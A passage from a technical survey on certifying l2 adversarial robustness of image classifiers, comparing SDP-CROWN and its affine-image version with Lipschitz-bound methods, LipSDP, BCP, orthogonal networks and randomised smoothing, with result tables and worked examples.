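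The inherited slope causes a second loss. Suppose the ball in the two-input example is centred at (0.5, 0.5) instead of the origin.

| Bound on −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), ball of radius 1 around (0.5, 0.5) | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation, slope −0.75 for each input | −2.561 |
| SDP-CROWN, same slope | −2.436 |
| SDP-CROWN's formula, slope −0.7 for each input | −2.414 |
| True minimum | −2.414 |

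The slope of −0.75 comes from the triangle's upper edge. Adjusting α cannot change it because α affects only the lower lines. The theorem allows any slope, and Chiu and colleagues mentioned in 2025 that a verifier could optimise g directly, but their main method kept the slope from α-CROWN.

The SDP-CROWN paper has no exactness result for general networks, so it compares measured offsets instead. Averaged over 90 margins on each of three trained networks, SDP-CROWN's offsets were consistently tighter than α-CROWN's. On the larger networks, α-CROWN's offsets worsened rapidly as the radius grew.

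### From one layer to a deep network

The formula needs a ball around the pre-activations of each layer. SDP-CROWN computes the ball's radius by multiplying ρ by the spectral norms of all weight matrices up to that layer. It then runs the usual backward pass and, at each ReLU layer, replaces the offset with h(g, λₖ), where λₖ is a parameter for that layer alone. The experiments used 300 gradient steps to adjust α and λ together.

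SDP-CROWN takes far less memory than a general SDP. It adds one number per layer to the parameters that α-CROWN already has. For the largest network tested, which has 65,546 neurons counting inputs and outputs, the lifted matrix in a general SDP would have about 2.1 billion distinct entries.

Chiu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on the function

−ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁))

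with a ball of radius 1 around (1, 1). Both inputs are non-negative there, so the function equals −|x₁ − x₂| and its minimum is −1.414. They obtain −2 with bound propagation and −1.414 with SDP-CROWN. But for simplicity they gave bound propagation limits from interval arithmetic, which are too wide here. If bound propagation computes these limits itself, as α-CROWN normally does, it finds the exact range, and its final bound is then also −1.414. The example explains the calculation well, but it is no evidence that SDP-CROWN is tighter on deep networks.

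### Results on retrained networks

The main experiment covers nine networks and the first 200 test images for each. Chiu and colleagues took the architectures from earlier research but retrained the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then trained a new copy from scratch to match its outputs, with a penalty on the spectral norms of the copy's weights.

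The table gives verified accuracy in percent. The branch-and-bound tools had a 300-second time limit. "Lipschitz product" is the simple method that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants.

| Network | ρ | PGD limit | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 | 41 | 38 | 36 | 1.5 | 29 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 19.5 | 17 | 16 | 0 | 77.5 |
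| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7.5 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 36 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 18 | 18 | 17.5 | 6 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5 | 46 | 31 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 22.5 | 39.5 |
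| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

On all eight convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN certified more images than any other tool and came within 3 to 10 percentage points of the PGD limit. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it certified 63.5% of the 200 images and left 18 undecided.

Chiu and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible. In their measurements, SDP-CROWN took between 0.7 and 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it took 73 seconds per image, compared with 47 for α-CROWN. The extra time is still small given the gain in precision.

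The comparison with α-CROWN makes the practical gain look larger than it is, because the retraining also made a much simpler method, the Lipschitz product, effective. SDP-CROWN was only 4 and 2.5 percentage points ahead of it on the two convolutional MNIST networks.

SDP-CROWN, like the Lipschitz product, benefits from the retraining because it uses the networks' spectral norms. It calculates its balls from these norms, so the balls stay small when the norms are small. The experiment therefore tests the method under favourable conditions. Chiu and colleagues say they retrained the networks to make meaningful l2 guarantees possible and the comparison between verifiers informative. That is a reasonable aim, but the experiment doesn't show how SDP-CROWN performs on a network that somebody else trained.

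The retrained networks are also less accurate. The small convolutional MNIST network classified 87.5% of the unaltered images correctly, while two networks with the same architecture, trained without a Lipschitz penalty, reached 98.5%. The retrained MLP, a fully connected network, reached 79%.

### The small network on which SDP-CROWN fell behind

The branch-and-bound tools did better than SDP-CROWN only on the MLP, which has just two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With so few ReLUs, splitting them into cases raised the share of images certified from α-CROWN's 1.5% to between 36% and 41%, but it took about 170 to 300 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

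The low-rank SDP certified 53% of images at about 18 minutes per image, so semidefinite programming itself is not the cause of the weakness. The low-rank SDP relaxes the whole network at once and uses pre-activation bounds from linear programs. SDP-CROWN instead relaxes one layer at a time, encloses each layer's values in a ball, and keeps a slope chosen for a box.

The 2026 follow-up by Chiu and colleagues supports this explanation. Their verifier optimises the slope as well as the offset. It certified 44% of the images on the MLP in 2.1 seconds each, and 49.5% with branch and bound. On the retrained networks it uses the same kind of balls as the original, so most of the first improvement probably comes from the free slope.

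Two of the 2025 figures for the MLP need caution. The 2026 paper gives a PGD limit of 50.5% for the same network and radius, below the 53% that the low-rank SDP supposedly certified. If both experiments used the same images and allowed the same perturbations, at least five of those certificates would be false. The certificates could still be valid, because Chiu and Zhang's program can restrict pixels to valid values and the later attack may not have done so. The 2026 paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

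The other is GCP-CROWN's 41%. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues added the l2 constraint to the program that generates its cutting planes. In 2026 they left the tool out because, they said, it "cannot generate proper cuts" for l2 perturbations. They do not say whether the earlier cuts were invalid or only ineffective. Either way, BICCOS and β-CROWN also beat the original SDP-CROWN on this network in both years.

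### Networks without Lipschitz training

To answer the question that the retraining left open, the 2026 paper also tests five convolutional networks that other researchers had trained without a Lipschitz penalty, some normally and some against attacks. The product of their spectral norms ranges from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the retrained networks. The Lipschitz product certified no images on any of the five.

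With the extension that combines balls or ellipsoids with separate limits, the original SDP-CROWN certified between 9% and 42% of the images, well below the PGD upper bounds of 53% to 98.5%. But it beat BICCOS on four of the five networks, so the method is useful beyond networks with small Lipschitz constants.

Chiu and colleagues attribute the remaining looseness to two sources. What they call functional loss comes from restricting the slope. Geometric loss comes from enclosing the pre-activations in a region that is too large. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid that is long in some directions and narrow in others. For example, take the matrix that they used as an illustration in 2025:

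```
W = | 0.5    0.5 |
    | 1.5   −0.5 |
```

It maps the unit ball to an ellipse with half-axes of 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest ball enclosing this ellipse has a radius of 1.62, which is far too wide in the narrow direction. (The 2025 paper gives a radius of 1.53, which would leave the tips of the ellipse outside, so the value needs recomputing before the example is used to test a program.) An ellipsoid whose axes follow the coordinates fits better but still cannot tilt.

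The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the exact description of the tilted set as all points Wx + b with x in the ball. It gives each neuron its own multiplier λᵢ instead of one for the whole layer. For a ball of radius 1, the dual problem then requires a number σ for which

σI − Wᵀ·diag(λ)·W is positive semidefinite

where diag(λ) is the matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal. A larger σ lowers the final bound, so the verifier wants the smallest one that meets the condition. Finding it exactly would mean solving a large SDP at every step.

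The original SDP-CROWN in effect used a cruder condition, setting σ to ‖W‖² times the largest multiplier. The new version adds the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of Wᵀ·diag(λ)·W to that row's diagonal entry. The matrix condition holds if σ is at least as large as every row's total. The verifier can also rescale the rows and columns with adjustable weights to make the totals smaller.

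With the two-by-two matrix above, suppose the first neuron's multiplier is 1 and the second's is 0. Every entry of Wᵀ·diag(λ)·W is then 0.25, so each row adds up to 0.5. The new condition gives σ = 0.5, the exact minimum, while the old one gives 2.62. In a convolutional layer, the entry for two pixels is nonzero only if some filter window covers both, so most entries are zero and a GPU can compute the row totals quickly.

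The table compares the two versions on the five networks. The time limit for branch and bound was 150 seconds.

| Network | ρ | PGD limit | BICCOS | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
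| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

The affine-image version certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the best earlier tool on each network. Chiu and colleagues apply the tilted description only to the first layer of these networks. In a separate comparison of average margins, optimising the slope tightens the bound, adding the tilted description tightens it further, and adjusting the weights in the row test gives the tightest bound.

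The more precise version is slower. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the new version took 21 to 25 seconds per image and the original took 7 to 8. With branch and bound, the average was 40 to 49 seconds, still less than half the time BICCOS took.

The MNIST radii are small. PGD broke no correctly classified images at radius 0.25 on the network with adversarial training, and only one at 0.15 on the other network. These tests therefore provide little evidence about larger radii, such as the 1.0 to 1.5 at which Chiu and Zhang tested the low-rank SDP on small fully connected networks. On the CIFAR-10 networks, where the attack succeeded more often, 11 to 14.5 percentage points remain undecided even with branch and bound.

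On all nine retrained networks, the affine-image version with branch and bound came within 2 percentage points of the PGD limit. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, it certified 70.5% against a limit of 72.5%, averaging 14 seconds. Such networks are no longer a good test for telling good l2 verifiers apart, and future comparisons will need harder networks.

### Use by other groups

Other researchers can already run the 2025 version without writing their own verifier. ADA-research's *Auto-Verify*, a package that installs and runs several verifiers through one interface, added l2 verification in November 2025 by integrating SDP-CROWN. Users can install it with one command and do not need MATLAB or a commercial SDP solver.

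Users could also get the method through α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition and is built on Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA*, a general library for bound propagation. The affine-image version already reuses α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound framework and replaces only the part that computes the bounds. This version currently supports only ReLU networks, and Chiu and colleagues leave other activations to future work.

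There is less independent evidence about precision. Maleki and Adibi, who work on cascades of verifiers, describe SDP-CROWN as much tighter than standard CROWN, but in a summary of earlier research. The verified accuracies given here for both versions come from the group that developed them, which also chose the networks and ran the competing tools. The group's 2026 paper reproduces its 2025 results for SDP-CROWN almost exactly. A test by outsiders, on networks they chose and with one fixed rule for valid pixels, would be more convincing and could also settle which figures for the small MNIST network are right.

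## How do other methods certify l2 robustness, and when are they preferable?

An SDP verifier takes a trained network and searches for a separate proof for each image. Lipschitz methods compute one bound on how fast the network's scores can change, which holds for all inputs, and use it to find a safe radius for any image almost instantly. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies the majority vote. Both can handle networks far too large for an SDP, but Lipschitz methods usually need a specially trained network, and smoothing replaces the original classifier with a different one.

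### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network's whole vector of scores, so that moving the input by a distance ρ moves this vector by at most Lρ. The lead of class i over class j is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead can change by at most √2·Lρ. No rival can overtake the predicted class as long as

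ρ < (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

If the predicted class leads by 2 and L = 1, the prediction cannot change within a radius of 1.41. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the guarantee that needs the least computation of any currently known, because each certificate takes one forward pass once L is available.

A large lead does not guarantee a large safe radius. Brau and colleagues plotted the lead around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. On an ordinary 56-layer network, the lead started at 10.2 but vanished within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least about 100. On a network built to have L = 1, the certified radius was 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

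### Why multiplying the layers' constants gives too much

The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is valid because a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. The bound would be exact only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs in between did not shrink it.

Take a network f(x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x) with two inputs and the matrices

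W₁ = diag(2, ½) and W₂ = diag(½, 2)

Each matrix has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But the second layer shrinks what the first one stretches, and f(x) is ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A chain of five such networks still computes ReLU(x), but the product of the norms is 1,024.

On the five networks that Chiu and colleagues tested without Lipschitz training, the product is so large that even a lead of 10 gives a radius of only 0.006 to 0.02.

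The version that Chiu and colleagues used in 2025 is slightly better and takes no extra effort. Its last factor is the length of the difference between two rows of the output matrix, instead of √2 times the norm of the whole matrix. This gives a separate bound for each rival class, never looser than the original one.

### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses semidefinite programming to find a better upper bound on L. It considers two inputs at once. Let Δx be the difference between them, Δy = WΔx the difference between the values that enter the hidden layer, and Δz the difference between the values that leave it. The slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so each Δzᵢ lies between 0 and Δyᵢ:

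Δzᵢ(Δyᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

LipSDP relies only on the ReLU's slope staying between 0 and 1, so the same program covers any activation with that property, such as tanh.

For a network with one hidden layer and output matrix U, the method assigns a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each neuron. Suppose that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖UΔz‖² − 2Σλᵢ·Δzᵢ(Δyᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz. In the real network the sum is never negative, so the output difference ‖UΔz‖ is at most L‖Δx‖, and L is a valid Lipschitz bound. The left side is a quadratic form, so the condition requires a certain matrix to be positive semidefinite. The entries of this matrix are linear in L² and the multipliers, so finding the smallest L² is an SDP.

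In the two-input example, the multipliers ¼ and 4 prove that L = 1, because the left side then becomes a sum of squares:

(Δx₁ − ½Δz₁)² + (Δx₂ − 2Δz₂)²

LipSDP therefore finds the true constant here, where the product of the norms is 4.

The multipliers must stay separate for each neuron. The 2019 theorem also allowed a full matrix of multipliers, but later researchers found counterexamples to that version, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) points out. Code that follows the original theorem could produce false certificates.

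### What LipSDP leaves out

The slope condition does not record which neurons are on, so LipSDP allows combinations of slopes that no input can produce. Consider the function

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP gives a bound of 2 because it lets both ReLUs have slope 1 at the same time. The SDP for a ball uses the exact ReLU inequalities, which on a ball of radius ρ around zero limit the first ReLU to at most ρ and the second to at least 0. It therefore gives the true maximum of ρ, while the Lipschitz bound gives 2ρ.

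Wang and colleagues distinguish the true constant from a "formal" one, which is the largest possible change if every neuron's slope could vary independently. For networks with one hidden layer, they cite a proof that the SDP bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal l2 constant. The proof reduces the task to a problem about matrix norms, for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP. In 2023, they knew of no such guarantee for deeper networks. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far the formal constant can exceed the true one, and it is twice as large in the example above.

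Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen and colleagues note. Programs that compute it exactly take exponential time, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026).

### Scaling LipSDP

LipSDP solves one program for the whole network instead of nine for every MNIST image, but its matrix still has a row for every neuron. One way to avoid a general SDP solver is to turn the program into an eigenvalue problem. Wang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for one hidden layer, where the SDP maximises ⟨M, X⟩ over positive semidefinite n-by-n matrices X with ones on the diagonal, and M is computed from the weights.

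Take any vector h whose entries add up to zero. Adding diag(h) to M leaves the objective unchanged, because every diagonal entry of X is 1. Since the trace of X is n, the objective is at most

n·λmax(M + diag(h))

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues showed that the smallest such value over all h equals the SDP's optimum. Every h gives a valid bound, so a solver can stop early without losing soundness.

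For deep networks, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two faster methods. EP-LipSDP also uses an eigenvalue problem and keeps LipSDP's optimal bound. ECLipsE constructs suitable multipliers from the structure of the matrix, and its bounds are nearly as tight in experiments. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states that LipSDP-based methods were still generally much less scalable than the product of norms.

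Splitting the program can remove its advantage. For training, ul Abdeen and colleagues divide the global condition into one small SDP per layer and project each onto random low-dimensional subspaces to save memory. They prove that the optimum of each layer's SDP is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives the ordinary product of norms, which is 4 instead of 1 in the two-input example. The split may still help keep norms small during training, but it does not give the tighter bound that makes LipSDP attractive for a finished network.

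Chiu and colleagues compared LipSDP with the product of norms on the networks they had retrained to have small norms. The table shows the share of 200 images certified and the total time to compute the Lipschitz bound for the three networks on which they could run LipSDP without splitting it.

| Network | Product of norms | LipSDP in two-layer pieces | LipSDP on the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
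| MNIST, MLP | 29% (0.02 s) | 29.5% (19 s) | 30.5% (62 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78% (875 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 37% (0.5 h) | 38.5% (1 h) |

LipSDP gained at most two percentage points, but these networks are a poor test of it because the retraining probably left little slack in the product for LipSDP to remove.

A global Lipschitz constant can also be too loose to certify images that a local analysis can. On the MLP, LipSDP certified 30.5% of the images. The low-rank SDP, which analyses each ball separately, certified about half but took far longer.

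### BCP

A developer can train a network so that a simple bound works well, instead of looking for a better bound on a finished network. BCP takes this approach. It uses Lipschitz constants to enclose a layer's possible values in a ball and interval arithmetic to enclose them in a box. The values lie in both, so the verifier can use the overlap.

For example, suppose two values lie in the ball of radius 1 around zero and in a box where the first is at most 1 in absolute value and the second at most 0.5. Their sum can be at most 1.41 given the ball alone, 1.5 given the box alone, and 1.37 given both. The gain is small here, but it can recur at each layer.

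BCP training favours weights that make this bound tight. PGD training lowers the error on attacked images but does not directly limit the norms or the intervals, so a PGD-trained network can be robust even when BCP's enclosures are too large to prove it. This is why BCP scores zero on the larger PGD-trained network in the ShenBao experiment.

### Networks built to have a constant of at most 1

A stricter approach uses an architecture whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, whatever the training data. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius is the top score's lead over the runner-up divided by √2. Ideally the layers are orthogonal, meaning they preserve all lengths. No layer then shrinks what another has stretched, so the product of the layers' norms can be close to the network's true constant.

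Brau and colleagues group the constructions by where they enforce the constraint:

- A penalty in the training objective pulls each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I. Training usually stops short of exact orthogonality, so this alone gives no strict guarantee.
- A fixed formula converts unconstrained parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this formula always produces a rotation, and the parameters only set its angle.
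- The optimiser itself moves along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that every training step ends on an allowed matrix.

The activation also matters, because a ReLU discards negative values, so a chain of ReLU layers with limited norms tends to compress differences between inputs. Many of these networks instead sort small groups of values or take absolute values, which preserves lengths. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks can also approximate every scalar function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

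A small Lipschitz constant makes certificates valid but not necessarily large. To certify a radius ε, the correct class must lead by more than √2·ε. Training therefore usually includes a loss that penalises smaller leads, such as

max(0, √2·ε − lead)

Without such a loss, the network may classify well while its certified radii stay close to zero.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) certified 67.13% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This was then the best result for deterministic certificates.

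*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest deterministic results in this line of work by early 2026, though later networks may have surpassed them. It updates orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image. The paper uses shifts because of a theorem that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps changes its sign. A LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and multiplies by the inverse matrix. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes absolute values of some channels.

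| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, because the training radius has to suit the test radius. Training for a radius of 1 gave ordinary accuracy 16 percentage points lower than training for 0.14.

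Part of the CIFAR-10 result comes from extra data. Without it, larger models became more accurate on unaltered images but lost certified accuracy, so Hu and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, which suggests that more data helps but that each further gain requires much more of it.

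The approach also restricts the architecture. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have proposed modified versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier architecture. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel (*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025).

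Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Randomized smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate, as Brau and colleagues explain. Small changes to the image change the distribution of its noisy copies only gradually, so the class probabilities cannot jump, even if f itself does. Φ⁻¹ of any class probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any f.

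Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. The transformed probabilities are 2.33 and −2.33. Moving the image by a distance d lowers the first and raises the second by at most 2d each. They can meet only when d reaches 1.16, which is the certified radius. If the boundary between the two classes of f is flat, they meet at exactly that distance, so the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

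### What the smoothed certificate covers

The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the base classifier, so a user gets it only by deploying the vote. On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has length 0.5·√784 = 14. Almost every noisy copy therefore lies far outside the certified ball of radius 1.16. The base classifier could be wrong throughout that ball with hardly any effect on the vote, so the certificate is no evidence that the base classifier is robust there.

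The certificate also comes with a confidence level, because the verifier can't compute p_A exactly for a large network and has to estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.5, every sampled copy gets the same class, and the user wants 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies, all in one class | Proven lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

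These radii use 1 − p_A as an upper bound on p_B. Even if every sample gets the same label, a small number of samples cannot certify a large radius, and each further increase in the radius takes many more samples. More noise would increase the radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

Hu and colleagues say that smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, so most experiments cover at most 1,000 images. They also argue that a false-certificate rate of up to 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strong as a general rule, since users can choose a higher confidence level and draw more samples, and deterministic certificates can also fail through rounding error. But the objection matters if someone needs a proof for a particular image, because smoothing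 always leaves a small chance of error.

Most base classifiers handle heavy noise badly. The leading remedy is to remove the noise with a diffusion model before classification, which lets developers use very large classifiers without retraining them. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, used a pretrained ImageNet classifier with 88.6% accuracy and tested certification on 250 images, with σ from 1.0 to 2.0. Retraining can still help, because the denoiser's mistakes change the images that the classifier receives. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the base classifier to cope with these mistakes and raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

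### Choosing a method

| Method | Works on an existing network? | Type of proof | Feasible size | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP for each ball | Yes | Deterministic | About 1,000 neurons with a general solver, 10,000 with a special one | High on shallow networks, lower with depth |
| SDP-CROWN | Yes, for ReLU networks | Deterministic | At least 65,000 neurons | Best when the layers' norms are small |
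| Product of norms | Yes, but the radius is often tiny | Deterministic | Very large | Low without special training |
| LipSDP | Yes | Deterministic | Between an SDP for each ball and the product of norms | Never worse than the product, but global |
| BCP | Usually needs BCP training | Deterministic | Larger than an SDP, and fast on GPUs | Good after BCP training |
| Network with constant 1 | No | Deterministic | 2 billion parameters | Depends on how steadily the lead falls towards the boundary |
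| Randomised smoothing | Yes, as part of a new classifier | Holds with a stated confidence | Any network that can run thousands of times per image | The best possible from the class probabilities alone |

The certified accuracies reported for these methods do not show which is the best verifier. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has been trained for its certificate, an SDP is usually applied to a network as given, and smoothing certifies a different classifier from the original network. The datasets and radii also differ. Singla and Feizi likewise call their own method "not comparable to randomized smoothing". A fair test of two verifiers would run both on the same network, with the same images and radius.

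SDP is most useful when the network is small and cannot be changed. An auditor may have to assess a model already in use, or a researcher may want to know whether PGD training produced real robustness. Smoothing cannot answer either question, because it certifies the majority vote over noisy copies of the input rather than the original network. A Lipschitz bound can, but on such networks it often certifies nothing, and the auditor cannot tell whether the network is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. An SDP reduces that uncertainty, though each image may take minutes. Wang and colleagues also suggest using SDPs on small networks to measure how much precision the faster methods lose. For a larger ReLU network that must stay unchanged, SDP-CROWN is the more realistic choice.

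If the developer can train a new model, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is usually preferable. It provides a deterministic radius for every image with almost no extra computation, so a running system can compute one for each new input. Brau and colleagues consider even relaxed verifiers too slow for that. The radius shows that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. The main drawback is lower accuracy on unperturbed images, which is still only 57% for the better of the two ImageNet networks.

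Smoothing is preferable when the model is too large to verify and too valuable to replace, or when it has attention layers. The user must be able to run the model thousands of times per certified image and accept a small probability of error.

Developers can also combine the methods, for example by using a Lipschitz bound as the first stage of a cascade. Singla and Feizi combined two kinds of certificate inside one network. They kept the Lipschitz constant at 1 up to the last hidden layer but replaced the final linear layer with a small network that has one hidden layer. Changing the image by ρ changes the small network's input by at most ρ, so a certificate for an l2 ball of radius ρ around that input also holds for the image. They certified the small network by bounding its curvature. If its hidden layer used ReLUs, an SDP would suit the problem well, because it handles an l2 ball and a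 single hidden layer well.
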